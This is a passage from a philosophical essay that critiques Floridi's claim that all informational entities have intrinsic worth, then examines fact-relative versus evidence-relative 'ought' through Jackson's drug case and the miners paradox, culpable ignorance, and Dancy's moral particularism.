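2. They deserve it because of properties they share with a wider class of things.
3. There is no good reason to draw the boundary of that class anywhere short of everything that exists.

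The first step is a criticism of Kant, who held that only rational and free beings have dignity and that everything else has a price. Floridi asks what a Kantian should say about Mary, who is born irreversibly brain-dead. If she has no claim to respect, anyone may dispose of her organs as they like. The Kantian could reply that she is still potentially free. If this means only that her freedom is logically possible, the same is true of a chicken. If it means that she has a real capacity for freedom, it is false, just as a man who has lost his legs no longer has the potential to run a marathon. If it means that she would have been free had things gone normally, it shows only that she would have deserved respect, not that she does.

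This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks rational freedom is the only source of worth, but it doesn't show what the other source is. Floridi distinguishes a person's local attributes, such as freedom, from attributes she inherits from a wider class, such as being alive. He suggests that Mary deserves respect at least as a living organism capable of feelings. But a brain-dead person has no feelings, so her worth would have to rest on life alone and, after her death, on her being an informational entity. Floridi accepts this last step, citing the *Iliad*, in which Apollo condemns Achilles for abusing Hector's corpse.

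There are other ways to explain why it was wrong for Achilles to drag Hector's body behind his chariot. Floridi himself recognises symbolic value, the kind a piece of cloth has when people respect it as a flag. Achilles may owe respect to Hector's body because it is the body of a man who wanted a burial and whose father wants to give him one. Few people would object if he dragged a lump of clay of the same weight, which has no such history. Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, concludes that Floridi's arguments are insufficient and that his thesis is implausible by ordinary intuitions. The example of the corpse supports that conclusion, because the intuition that dragging it is wrong disappears if the object has no connection with a person.

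The third step addresses people who think only living things have intrinsic value. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor argued that a thing has intrinsic value if and only if it has a good of its own, meaning that others can benefit or harm it, and its flourishing is good. He thought that plants and animals meet this condition but lifeless things do not. Floridi replies that the condition is too broad, because a company or a political party can also flourish or suffer harm. He also considers it too narrow, because it excludes God, who cannot be harmed if God exists, and the giant Buddha statues of Bamiyan, which could not flourish. He thinks both deserve respect. He therefore replaces benefit and harm with enhancement and damage, and flourishing with existence. On the revised condition, a thing has intrinsic value if it can be enhanced or damaged and its existence as that thing is good.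 Floridi holds that everything that exists meets this condition.

The revision assumes most of what Floridi needs to prove, because saying that the existence of everything is good already implies that everything has worth. Damage is also a weaker notion than harm. A knife's going blunt is bad for the cook but not for the knife, whereas drought is arguably bad for the tree itself. Brey, in *Do we have moral duties towards information objects?*, finds no convincing argument in Floridi that everything that exists has some minimal intrinsic value. Doyle, in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that Floridi fails to justify extending the moral community beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Things can go badly for such beings from their own point of view, which is a reason to draw the boundary there, so Floridi is wrong to call it arbitrary.

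### Who has to prove what

Floridi replies that the burden of proof is on such critics. He would treat everything as valuable by default, until "proven guilty", because we lack arguments against its value. He presents this as elementary logic, in which a claim is true if its denial is false. But lacking an argument for the denial does not show that the denial is false. For example, nobody has an argument that the number of stars is odd, but it does not follow that the number is even. Logic gives just as much support to the opposite default, which treats things as worthless in themselves until someone shows otherwise.

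Floridi also appeals more directly to intuition. He compares two worlds that are exactly alike except that a unique database survives in one of them, and he thinks that world is very slightly better. The example is well designed because it removes every use the database might have had. Some people will share his judgement, perhaps because they find it hard to stop imagining someone reading it, but the example gives everyone else no further reason to agree.

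Floridi also proposes a foundation modelled on the legal trust, in which trustees manage property for the benefit of others. In his version, the property is the whole of reality, past and current generations of agents are the donors, current agents are the trustees, and current and future agents and patients are the beneficiaries. This is an attractive account of what people owe future generations, but extending it to stones requires assuming that a stone can be a beneficiary, which is the point in dispute.

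The theory might also be too demanding, since fishing, felling trees and killing insects all destroy informational entities. Floridi compares this complaint to rejecting a true account of how to win an Olympic gold medal because winning takes too much effort. He thinks everyone does some evil and a good agent does more good than evil. He is right that a standard can be hard to meet and still be correct. But Siponen's main objection in the cockroach case is that killing it doesn't seem wrong at all, not even as a small evil outweighed by a larger good.

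Capurro goes further than the other critics and denies that things have value in themselves. He thinks value arises from people's relations with each other and with things. Diamonds have value because people exchange and use them, while people, who do the valuing, have no price and are "invaluable". Floridi objects that if humans are things and things have no value, humans have none either. Capurro answers that humans are not things. Floridi's better reply is that valuing may recognise worth instead of creating it, and he asks whether a person nobody valued would have no value. Surely she would still have some, but this shows only that a person's worth doesn't depend on other people's opinion of her. A database nobody valued would have no point of view, so the example doesn't settle whether it would have any worth.

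### Acts that matter only together

Someone judging an action sometimes cannot tell how good or bad its effects are without knowing what other people did. Logicians have a related idea called distributed knowledge. If Ann knows that the key is in the desk or the car, and Ben knows that it isn't in the desk, neither knows where it is, but they could work it out by combining what they know. Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, describes a similar effect in ethics, where individually negligible acts add up to something good or bad.

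Suppose that during a drought, each of a town's 10,000 households draws 120 litres a day from a river whose fish die if the daily total exceeds 1,000,000 litres. The town takes 1,200,000 litres, so the fish die. If the town had only 8,000 households, the same use per household would total 960,000 litres and the fish would live. But if just one of the 10,000 households stopped drawing water, the total would still be 1,199,880 litres and the fish would die.

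The town as a whole has done something bad, but the verdict on one household depends on the standard used. By a standard that counts only the difference each act makes, the household did nothing wrong. By a standard of fair shares, it took 20 litres more than its equal share of 100. In the smaller town an equal share would be 125 litres, and the same household would not have exceeded it. A judge who uses the second standard therefore has to know how many other households there are.

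Some cases of collective wrongdoing are simpler because each person's act, unlike drawing water, is wrong in itself. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, mentions collective responsibility that reduces to a sum of individual acts, each already good or bad. If a crowd stones a man, every throw is an assault, and a judge can condemn it without considering the other throws.

Distributed morality is a good reason to widen the context to include other agents, but not to include everything about them. A stranger's tap can affect the verdict on a household, but only through the number of households and the total they draw. Once a judge knows these and the river's limit, knowing the neighbours' names or motives doesn't help her answer this question. The example therefore doesn't support fullness, the claim that nobody can rule out any part of the context in advance.

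Floridi uses the word infraethics for the conditions that make moral behaviour easier or harder without being good or bad themselves. A public gauge showing the level of the river would be one. It would tell considerate households when to cut back, and it would tell a selfish one when to fill its tank before the restrictions start. It would also affect blame, since a household that has no gauge to look at may have no evidence that the fish are in danger. ("Neutral" can only refer to the behaviour that the gauge encourages, because on Floridi's theory the gauge has some worth just by existing.)

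### Keeping the model without the theory of value

Someone can use Floridi's model of an action, with its agent, patients, messages and surroundings, and still reject his account of what makes the action good or bad. Suppose the neurologist's patient drives forty people a day in one case and works alone at a desk in another. A utilitarian would probably approve of the call about the driver, because it protects the passengers, and condemn the call about the clerk, because it takes away his privacy and makes nobody safer. Someone who thinks doctors may break a confidence only to prevent serious harm would reach the same verdicts, and neither person has to believe that a medical record has worth of its own.

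Floridi partly agrees. He thinks theories that judge by human or biological interests are "perfectly justified in doing so", and that his own often complements them. He objects more strongly to a narrower kind of information ethics. According to Floridi, Mathiesen limited the subject in 2004 to the informational needs and states of the moral agent, and presented this as the only correct interpretation. Such an ethics leaves out how the neurologist's call affected the driver, so it loses a useful part of the model as well as the theory of value.

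Defenders of fullness who reject the theory of value lose one argument that supports their position. Suppose that two routes for a new road are equally good, except that one would crush a certain stone. If the stone has even minimal worth, the builders should choose the other route. The same argument works for any entity whose destruction could break a tie, so minimal worth would make a very large part of the context relevant to some verdict. That would not establish fullness, because no stone could change the verdict if one of the options were torture and torture is always wrong. Someone who denies that the stone has any worth can still accept that the verdict on the neurologist depends on whether her patient drives a bus.

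## Whose information counts

Whether the neurologist should ring the bus company depends on whether her patient drives a bus, and she can be wrong about that. If he resigned this morning without telling her, everything she knows still favours the call, although the facts count against it. The informational context includes both the facts and her beliefs about them, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide which to use.

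### Three senses of "ought"

The fact-relative and evidence-relative verdicts on the nurse's injection correspond to two senses of "ought". In the fact-relative sense, a person ought to do what is best given all the facts, and in the evidence-relative sense, what is best given the evidence available to her. Philosophers add a belief-relative sense, in which she ought to do what is best given her beliefs, however she formed them.

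In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman uses "best" to mean whatever a moral theory ranks first, which could be respecting rights or showing compassion rather than producing the best consequences. He describes a case in which the three senses of "ought" require different actions. A doctor called Jill can treat her patient John with drug A, B or C. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her indicates C. She therefore ought to give A in the fact-relative sense, B in the belief-relative sense and C in the evidence-relative sense.

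The three labels come from Derek Parfit. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates his distinctions with someone who takes candy from a baby out of meanness, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. The theft saves the baby's life, so it is right by the facts but wrong by the thief's beliefs. Someone else might read a warning on the wrapper, fail to draw the obvious conclusion, and let the baby keep the candy out of kindness. Letting the baby keep it is wrong by the facts and by the evidence, but not by the person's beliefs.

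Parfit called an act wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong were the agent's beliefs true. This definition works well for someone who is sure that the candy is safe, but less well for someone who thinks there is an even chance that it is poisoned. She has no definite belief about the candy that we could suppose to be true, so we need probabilities to evaluate her act.

### A safe drug and two risky ones

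Frank Jackson published a case of this kind in 1991, which *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) quotes in full. John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint, and Jill has three drugs to choose from. One is very likely to relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

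Jackson's description contains no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death −1000, and that the safe drug is certain to produce a partial cure. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The safe drug has an expected value of 90. Each of the other two has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−1000) = −450.

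Jill should surely give the safe drug. Yet she knows that it is not the best drug for John, because one of the others would cure him completely. In the case of drugs A, B and C, she could at least believe that she was giving him the best one.

Zimmerman points out that the option that is probably best is not always the right choice either. Suppose new research makes Jill 95% sure which of the risky drugs is the cure. That drug is now very probably the best of the three, but its expected value is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 45, half that of the safe drug. She would have to be more than about 99.1% sure for the risky drug to be the better choice.

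The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. If the wrong drug left John with a slightly worse partial cure, worth 85, then a risky drug would have an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 85 = 92.5, and Jill should take the gamble. The ranking of the outcomes and their probabilities would be the same as before. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) make the same point in *Ifs and Oughts* about a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. It is very likely that no car is coming and that speeding through would be best, but whether she should risk it depends on whether the hazard is a collision or a mud puddle.

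### The miners

Donald Regan described a case with the same structure in 1980, and Parfit turned it into a story about a mine. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. A flood is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, each shaft half fills and the miner lowest down drowns. If the two locations are equally likely, the numbers saved are as follows.

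| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane think it is obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and they expect this to follow from most moral theories. Blocking a shaft saves more miners in expectation only when the rescuers are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

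But the rescuers would also naturally accept that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and block B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers either ought to block A or ought to block B. That contradicts the conclusion that they ought to block neither.

Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid the contradiction by denying that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", is always valid. They argue that most everyday uses of the rule are still legitimate. Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, keeps the rule and rejects the two conditionals, at least in the sense that creates the paradox. In the philosophy of language, Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) takes up Kolodny and MacFarlane's demand that a theory of "ought" explain both why "ought" depends on information and why modus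 ponens fails.

Andrić's solution seems to give up less. Someone who rejects the two conditionals can still accept that if the rescuers *know* the miners are in A, they ought to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane regard losing the plainer version, without "know", as a significant drawback, but the rescuers could never act on that version without first finding out where the miners are.

Even in the fact-relative sense, what an agent ought to do can depend on their ignorance. Suppose the miners are in A, so that, given the facts, the rescuers ought to block A. Blocking A means blocking a shaft, but *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) argues that whether they ought to block a shaft depends on which one they would choose. If, not knowing where the miners are, they would guess wrongly and block B, a kind and all-knowing adviser would not tell them just to "block a shaft", because the facts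 include how they would act on that instruction.

### The case for judging by the facts

Objectivists such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson hold that what we ought to do is fact-relative. Their best argument comes from advice. Suppose the rescuers have decided that they ought to block neither shaft when a woman who has heard tapping from shaft A runs up and tells them, "No, you ought to block A." She appears to be contradicting them, and to be right. If they had only been claiming that their own evidence supported blocking neither, their claim would have been true and she would have had nothing to correct. Thomson said that when someone asked for her moral advice, she took her job to be finding out what was the case, not what the person believed.

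Later discoveries seem to correct earlier verdicts in the same way. If a man takes a coat from a cloakroom, reasonably believing it is his, and then learns from the label that it isn't, he will probably say that he shouldn't have taken it. He is unlikely to say that he was right to take it and that his obligations changed when he read the label.

The main objection is that the facts can't guide someone who doesn't know them. Moore's answer was that we can go by what is probably best. This doesn't help Jill, who is certain that the safe drug is not best. Kiesewetter argues that objectivism even misguides her. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If Jill is an objectivist, she believes that she ought not to give the safe drug, so rationality requires her to intend not to give it. She would then be taking a 50% risk of killing John to cure a rash.

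Some objectivists reply that Jill would be to blame for gambling even though giving the safe drug is wrong. Kiesewetter answers that this doesn't explain how she could work out what to do. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a later book by Zimmerman, suggests a better reply for the objectivist. Conscientious people avoid doing what they know to be wrong because they can usually find an option that isn't wrong. Jill can't identify one, so she knowingly does a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one.

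This is coherent, though it would be odd for Jill to hand over a harmless drug while thinking "I know this is wrong". The fact-relative verdict also barely guides her choice. To choose between a small wrong and the risk of a large one, she has to consider how bad each would be and how likely it is, which is what opponents of objectivism recommend.

Objectivists can deny that a correct moral theory must always be able to guide people. In *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, Fox (2019) therefore tries to refute objectivism from the weaker premise that a theory can *sometimes* correctly guide someone. A theory correctly guides someone when she does what it requires because she correctly recognises that it requires it. Fox argues that this could never happen if objectivism were true.

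Fox's argument also assumes that an objectivist about action must be an objectivist about belief, who holds that the facts rather than the evidence determine what we ought to believe. An objectivist might instead say that the evidence determines what Jill ought to believe and the facts determine what she ought to do. Fox replies with a simpler case, in which all Jill's evidence supports prescribing a pill that is in fact lethal. On this mixed view, Jill ought to believe that she ought to prescribe the pill, but she ought not to intend to prescribe it. This result is uncomfortable, but some objectivists may be willing to accept it as a consequence of misleading evidence.

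### Zimmerman's evidence-based view

Zimmerman was an objectivist himself until Jackson's case changed his mind, which he says took several years. Some of his friends still say that Jill ought to give John whichever drug would cure him completely. Zimmerman thinks they don't mean it, because in her place they would give the safe drug without hesitation. But an objectivist who thinks it sensible to do a small wrong would also give the safe drug without hesitation, so this doesn't show what his friends believe.

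His alternative is the Prospective View, on which people ought to choose the option that is most reasonable from a moral point of view, given their evidence. He allows for complications, but a first approximation to the prospective value of an action *a* is

PV(*a*) = Σᵢ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *a*) × *v*(*o*ᵢ),

where *o*ᵢ are the possible outcomes, *p*(*o*ᵢ | *a*) is the probability of each on the evidence if the agent does *a*, and *v*(*o*ᵢ) is its value. For Jill's drugs, the formula gives 90 and −450, as before.

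People can also be uncertain about value. The review of Zimmerman's later book describes a case in which Jill can prepare either of two complete cures, but one requires killing a dog and the other requires wiping out the last of a species of lichen. Someone she trusts tells her that one of these would sacrifice something of immense importance, but won't say which. Jill has all the medical facts, yet she should give the safe drug. Zimmerman therefore makes *v* depend on the evidence too. He accepts the consequence that someone with badly distorted moral evidence, perhaps from a skewed upbringing, could be obliged to do great evil.

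W. D. Ross and H. A. Prichard had gone further and made obligation depend on belief. On their view, people could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. The evidence-relative view avoids this problem, since a doctor who ignores a test result still has the result as evidence. But it depends on distinguishing the evidence available to a person from the evidence she lacks, and Zimmerman admits he has little to say about what makes evidence available.

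In 2011 Holly Smith presented a case that led Michael Zimmerman to change his view. Harry, a doctor, has three treatments, each of which might cure his patient. The first risks the loss of a foot, the second the loss of the left hand, which is worse, and the third the loss of the right hand, which is worse still. Harry's evidence determines all the probabilities, but he has no time to work them out. A reliable colleague tells him that the first treatment does not have the highest prospective value. If Harry is conscientious, he will choose it anyway, because he can't tell which of the other two is better and either could do more harm.

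Jackson's objection to objectivism now applies to the evidence-based view, because Harry is right to take the cautious option even though he knows that his evidence doesn't favour it. Zimmerman responded by counting only the evidence that an agent has used, so Harry's obligation depends on his justified degrees of confidence.

The revised view can guide Harry, but it makes other people's rights depend on what he happens to believe. If you borrow a book, promise to return it and then forget, you may no longer have any justified beliefs that favour returning it. You would then have no obligation to return the book, and its owner would have no right to get it back, which is very hard to accept.

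Advice is also a problem for the Prospective View. Suppose you must choose between two actions, one of which will end in disaster, and you ask a trusted expert which to take. If she maliciously recommends the disastrous one, your evidence will then favour it, so on this view her advice will be true. Kiesewetter thinks that a view of this general kind can explain advice if it takes into account that the relevant evidence may change before the agent acts. In *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018), he also raises two objections to Zimmerman's version, on which the agent's present evidence determines the value of her options.

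Kolodny and MacFarlane consider the reply that the woman's warning makes itself true by giving the rescuers new evidence. They object that this doesn't explain why she says "No", since the rescuers' earlier conclusion and her later one would both be true. The reply also fails if the rescuers have good reason to distrust her. They would then gain no new evidence, so her claim that they ought to block A would be false even though she knows where the miners are.

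### One word or several

Perhaps the rescuers and the woman are both right because they use "ought" in different senses. The rescuers mean that their evidence favours blocking neither shaft, and she means that the facts favour blocking A. Parfit recommended using all the senses, because otherwise people "may needlessly disagree". This is the best argument for the view, and it explains why the objectivist's verdict and Zimmerman's can both seem obviously correct.

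Zimmerman objects that distinguishing three senses of "ought" doesn't help the person who has to act. Suppose Jill asks what she ought to do about John, and a well-informed friend tells her that objectively she ought to give him drug A, subjectively drug B and prospectively drug C. She can give only one of them, and she still doesn't know which to choose. Fox points out that adding "all things considered" won't help, because that phrase could have the same three senses.

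Kolodny and MacFarlane add that two or three senses of "ought" wouldn't be enough. In another version of the mine case, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about what the water will do. If they leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, seal off A and send all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will divide between the shafts and only one miner will drown, wherever the miners are. The adviser tells the rescuers that they ought to block A. His "ought" seems to need a separate sense, because the facts favour another option, which would save all ten, and the rescuers' evidence doesn't favour blocking A either.

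The obvious repair is to give "ought" a single meaning that is relative to a body of information. We can then ask what Jill ought to do given all the facts, or given only her evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine discusses this proposal but objects that "given only" is hard to understand. We can't say whether a woman ought to keep a promise given only that she made it, because the answer depends on whether she made it freely, and any world containing the promise would also contain a fact of that kind. This is a good objection to judging an act by one isolated fact, but it has less force in Jill's case. Her evidence leaves open many complete worlds, and she can weigh them by their probabilities. One risky drug is the cure in half of these worlds, and the other is the cure in the rest.

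Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, hold a view of this kind, on which "ought" is relative both to information and to standards. They reply to Kolodny and MacFarlane that people deliberating fundamentally care about promoting certain values rather than settling whether some proposition is true. On this account, the rescuers want to get the miners out alive, so they will welcome the woman's news whether or not it contradicts what they said, and her "No" makes sense as a rejection of their plan.

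This also helps explain why conscientious people look for more evidence before they act. Some critics of Zimmerman take this as a sign that such people are trying to discover what they ought to do given the facts. The rescuers would listen for tapping because it might help them save a tenth miner. But when Jill asks what to do now, she still has to decide which information to put in the gap. She can't use information she doesn't have, so the evidence-relative sense seems to be the one that matters for her own decision. An adviser who knows more can do better by sharing what she knows.

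### Blame and culpable ignorance

Blame depends on the agent's information in a different way. Alongside his remark that responsibility tends to increase with information, Floridi mentions the Christian idea that even the worst sins are forgivable if the sinner, properly informed, would have acted differently. Among his examples of what ignorance can do is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. (Oedipus is a less clear case than he looks. An oracle had told him that he would kill his father, which was some reason not to kill an older stranger on the road.)

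Taken literally, Floridi's remark would let people reduce their responsibility by avoiding information. Suppose a nurse leaves a patient's chart closed because she suspects it contains a refusal and would rather not know. She has less information than a nurse who reads every chart, but she is more to blame than a nurse who had no chart to read. Floridi also says we may expect an agent to use whatever information she can muster, so her responsibility depends on both what she knew and what she could and should have found out.

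Culpable ignorance is ignorance for which the agent is at fault. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith divided such cases into an earlier act that leaves the agent ignorant, which she called the benighting act, and a later wrong that the agent does unwittingly. Leaving the chart closed is the benighting act, and the injection that follows is the unwitting wrong.

Zimmerman uses this structure to argue that ignorance excuses much more often than people suppose, and Gideon Rosen has reached a similarly sceptical conclusion about blame. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* sets out Zimmerman's argument in steps, which come to this:

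1. Someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if she had control over it.
3. People don't control their beliefs directly, so any control she had came through something she did or failed to do earlier.
4. She is to blame for that earlier act or omission only if she believed at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance of its wrongness goes back to something earlier still.
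5. So whenever someone is to blame for acting in ignorance, her blame goes back to something that she believed to be wrong when she did it.

Suppose the nurse wasn't suspicious of the cloudy vial because she hadn't read a bulletin about spoiled stock. If she threw the bulletin away knowing that she shouldn't, we can blame her for that and for what followed. If she merely forgot to read it, then on Zimmerman's view she is blameless unless her forgetting resulted from an earlier failing that she knew was wrong, and there may not be one. Most people would still blame her for being careless.

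One reply mentioned in the review is that nobody has shown how rarely ignorance goes back to a knowing wrong. Zimmerman accepts that this is an empirical question and doesn't try to settle it. Another reply comes from Aquinas, who thought that ignorance doesn't excuse someone who would have done the same thing anyway. This fits the idea of forgiveness that Floridi mentions, and it seems right about a nurse who would have injected the cloudy drug even if she had known it was spoiled, but it doesn't settle the case of a nurse who would have stopped had she known.

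The disagreement about her is mostly about step 1. Someone who thinks blame can attach to a lack of care will say that she is to blame for not paying enough attention to something that could kill her patient, and that this inattention explains her ignorance without any separate fault. Zimmerman thinks that blame requires some awareness of doing wrong. Examples seem unlikely to persuade either side, because each will describe the careless nurse in its own way. *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (Robichaud 2025), a review of another book by Zimmerman, reports that several prominent accounts of when ignorance excuses have appeared over the past 25 years.

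If blame depends on belief, a person can also be blameworthy without doing wrong. Zimmerman calls such cases "accuses", by analogy with excuses. Suppose a nurse is convinced, against all her evidence, that a vial contains poison, and she injects it into a patient she hates. The vial actually contains the antibiotic he needs. The injection was right by the facts and by her evidence, but she is as much to blame as if the vial had contained poison, so a judge who knows only that the patient was cured doesn't know enough to assess her blame.

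### Facts the agent could not have had

The phrase "full informational context" is ambiguous until somebody specifies whose information it covers. This affects fullness, the claim that nobody can rule out any part of the context in advance. Two nurses might have identical evidence even though only one has a correctly labelled vial. If "ought" is evidence-relative, both nurses ought to do the same thing, and no hidden fact about a vial's contents could change that. Fullness is then false, though someone could still defend the narrower claim that any part of the *agent's evidence* might change the verdict.

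If "ought" is fact-relative, the contents of the vial can change the verdict, so this argument doesn't refute fullness. But then the nurse had no way of reaching that verdict when she picked up the syringe. A formal model can keep an agent's beliefs separate from the true state of the world, but someone still has to decide which of the two the verdict depends on.

Suppose a hospital committee reviews the neurologist's call and learns that the driver had resigned that morning. It can reasonably conclude that it would have been better if she hadn't called, and it might advise doctors to check whether a patient still has the job. But if the committee also finds that she ought to have taken the resignation into account, it may be judging her in hindsight rather than by what could have guided her decision. That depends on whether she could have found out about the resignation. The driver was in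 her clinic that day, and she could have asked him.

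## Which features of the context make an action right or wrong

Suppose the neurologist does ask, and the driver says he still has his job and will be driving a bus at four. He also mentions that his sister lives by the sea. Unlike his job, where his sister lives seems irrelevant to whether the neurologist should ring the company, although one could make up a story in which it mattered. Anyone who thinks the verdict depends on the whole context has to explain this difference.

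The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has written about such differences since 1983. He opposes the common assumption that we can be sure whether a feature counts for or against an action before we have looked at the rest of the case. Levine illustrates this assumption with adultery in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*. We may not know what to think of a particular affair that involves deceit and broken promises but also love and happiness, yet we think we know which of these features count against it and which count in its favour.

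### Reasons that come and go

Borrowing a book from a friend normally gives you a reason to return it to her. But if she stole it from the library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it gives you no reason at all to return it to her. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but not if somebody forced you to make it. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a set of seminar notes on Dancy's work, lists these cases alongside others in which a feature counts the opposite way from usual. For example, pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but when Little Joe squashes worms for fun, Dancy thinks his pleasure counts against it.

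This view is called the holism of reasons. Its opponents, the atomists, can say that a forced promise still counts for something but is outweighed by other considerations. We can test this by asking what you owe after breaking the promise. If you miss lunch with a friend to take a child to hospital, you owe the friend an explanation, which suggests that your promise still counted. But if a man with a knife makes you promise to bring him money and you don't, you owe him nothing. The test supports Dancy about forced promises, though it doesn't help with Little Joe. A utilitarian would say that Joe's pleasure reflects badly on him but still makes the outcome slightly better.

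In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy also argues from reasons outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks it would be very strange if moral reasons worked differently from all others. According to the seminar notes, not everyone who studies knowledge would accept his description of the example. One could say that the red appearance is still some reason to believe the thing is red, but that your knowledge of the drug outweighs it. The analogy therefore gives holism only modest support.

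Holism doesn't entail fullness, the view that any feature could matter. Imagine a morality in which pleasure counts in favour of an action unless the pleasure is malicious, and nothing else ever matters. Holism is true of this morality because pleasure is a reason in some cases but not in others, while fullness is false because some features, such as who owns a book, never matter. Fullness doesn't entail holism either. If everything had the minimal worth that Floridi gives it, anything could matter by breaking a tie, but each thing would count the same way in every case, so fullness would be true and holism false.

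### Enablers, defeaters and intensifiers

If a feature counts in one case but not in another, some other difference between the cases must explain why. Dancy sorts these differences by what they do, and the neurologist's call can illustrate each kind.

A reason counts for or against an action, as the danger that the driver could have a seizure with forty people on board counts for the call. An enabler allows something else to be a reason without itself counting in favour of the action. The manager's authority to take the driver off the road is an enabler, because without it the danger wouldn't be a reason to ring this particular manager. A defeater, which Dancy also calls a disabler, stops something from being a reason. If the manager already knew about the epilepsy, the danger would be just as real, but it would no longer be a reason to tell him. An intensifier makes a reason stronger, and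 an attenuator makes it weaker. The danger would be a stronger reason to ring if nobody else could warn the company, and a weaker one if a colleague was probably about to ring.

Some critics reply that Dancy has left out part of each reason. On their view, the reason to return the book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and the reason to keep a promise is that you made it freely. They argue that these fuller reasons always count the same way, so the examples don't support holism.

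Dancy answers that the absence of a threat doesn't count in favour of doing anything. If you promised to feed a neighbour's cat, you feed it because you promised, and it would be odd to add "and because she didn't threaten me". He also thinks that if the reason included the absence of a threat, it would keep growing. A promise to do something immoral may not count either, so the critic would have to add that the act is not immoral, and further exceptions may follow until the reason includes nearly everything about the situation.

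The seminar notes reply that it is hard to think of more than three or four such additions for any of Dancy's cases. That seems right, partly because a word like "freely" excludes threats at knifepoint, blackmail and hypnosis without listing them. However, someone judging whether a promise was made freely may still have to ask about all three.

### Grounds and supervenience

Dancy and these critics disagree about exactly which features a reason includes, but on either view it includes only a few. Far more features could have changed the verdict. The nurse's injection was wrong because the patient had refused it, but it might not have been wrong if, for example, he had since changed his mind, had been delirious when he refused, or had been about to infect a whole city.

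The refusal grounds the verdict, meaning that it makes the injection wrong. The other items are part of what the verdict supervenes on. Moral properties supervene on non-moral ones if two possible actions can't differ morally without also differing non-morally. If another injection and its surroundings had all the same non-moral features, that injection would be wrong too. According to *Naturalism and Normativity*, even Dancy believes this.

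Dancy calls the relation between an action's grounds and its rightness or wrongness "resultance". His paper *On Moral Properties* identifies it with the "because" in "that was wrong because it was dishonest". He argues there that if one action is right because it has certain features, another action with those features may still be wrong, since it may have a further feature that acts as a defeater. The verdict is guaranteed to be the same, however, if the two actions are alike in every respect.

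Fullness is plausible as a claim about supervenience. Almost any feature of the context can matter, because people can make promises about almost anything. Suppose the neurologist has promised her husband never to make work calls from a red telephone. The colour of the telephone then determines whether her call breaks a promise and, if the other considerations are evenly balanced, whether she should make the call. A similar promise could make the sister's address or the number of birds on the roof matter. But if some kinds of action are wrong whatever else is true, no promise can make other features affect whether they are wrong.

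It is implausible that every feature of the situation helps to make an action wrong. If it did, the nurse who ignored her patient's refusal would have wronged the patient partly because of the colour of the curtains. No two actions would be wrong for the same reason, because no two situations are alike in every detail. And if the nurse apologised for ignoring the refusal, she would be mentioning only a tiny part of what made her action wrong.

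Supervenience also doesn't provide useful moral principles. In theory, one could describe the injection and its surroundings completely and add that any action fitting the description is wrong. This would be a true generalisation with no exceptions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that it isn't a principle, because it is full of irrelevant information and explains nothing. *Particularism and Supervenience* defends a more specific version of supervenience, meant to explain how non-moral features make an action wrong. This version has to distinguish relevant features, such as the refusal, from irrelevant ones, such as the curtains.

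### From holism to particularism

Particularism is the view that morality needs no principles. Dancy's version, in *Ethics Without Principles*, is that moral thought and judgement would be possible without a suitable supply of principles. Chappell (2005), in a review also titled *Ethics without Principles*, says this is obviously true if read literally, since people could make moral judgements without principles even if they made them badly. The interesting question is whether people can judge well without principles.

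If holism is true, rules such as "a promise always counts in favour of keeping it" are false. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism still allows for principles, because a principle can specify when a feature counts and when it doesn't. The rules of chess, for example, state how a pawn's moves depend on the rest of the game. McKeever and Ridge suggest that Kant treated happiness similarly. For him, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise it doesn't count at all.

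Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are never good. They seem right that holism alone doesn't settle the matter, but this doesn't show that the list of enablers and defeaters is finite. Richard Holton defends an intermediate view, on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

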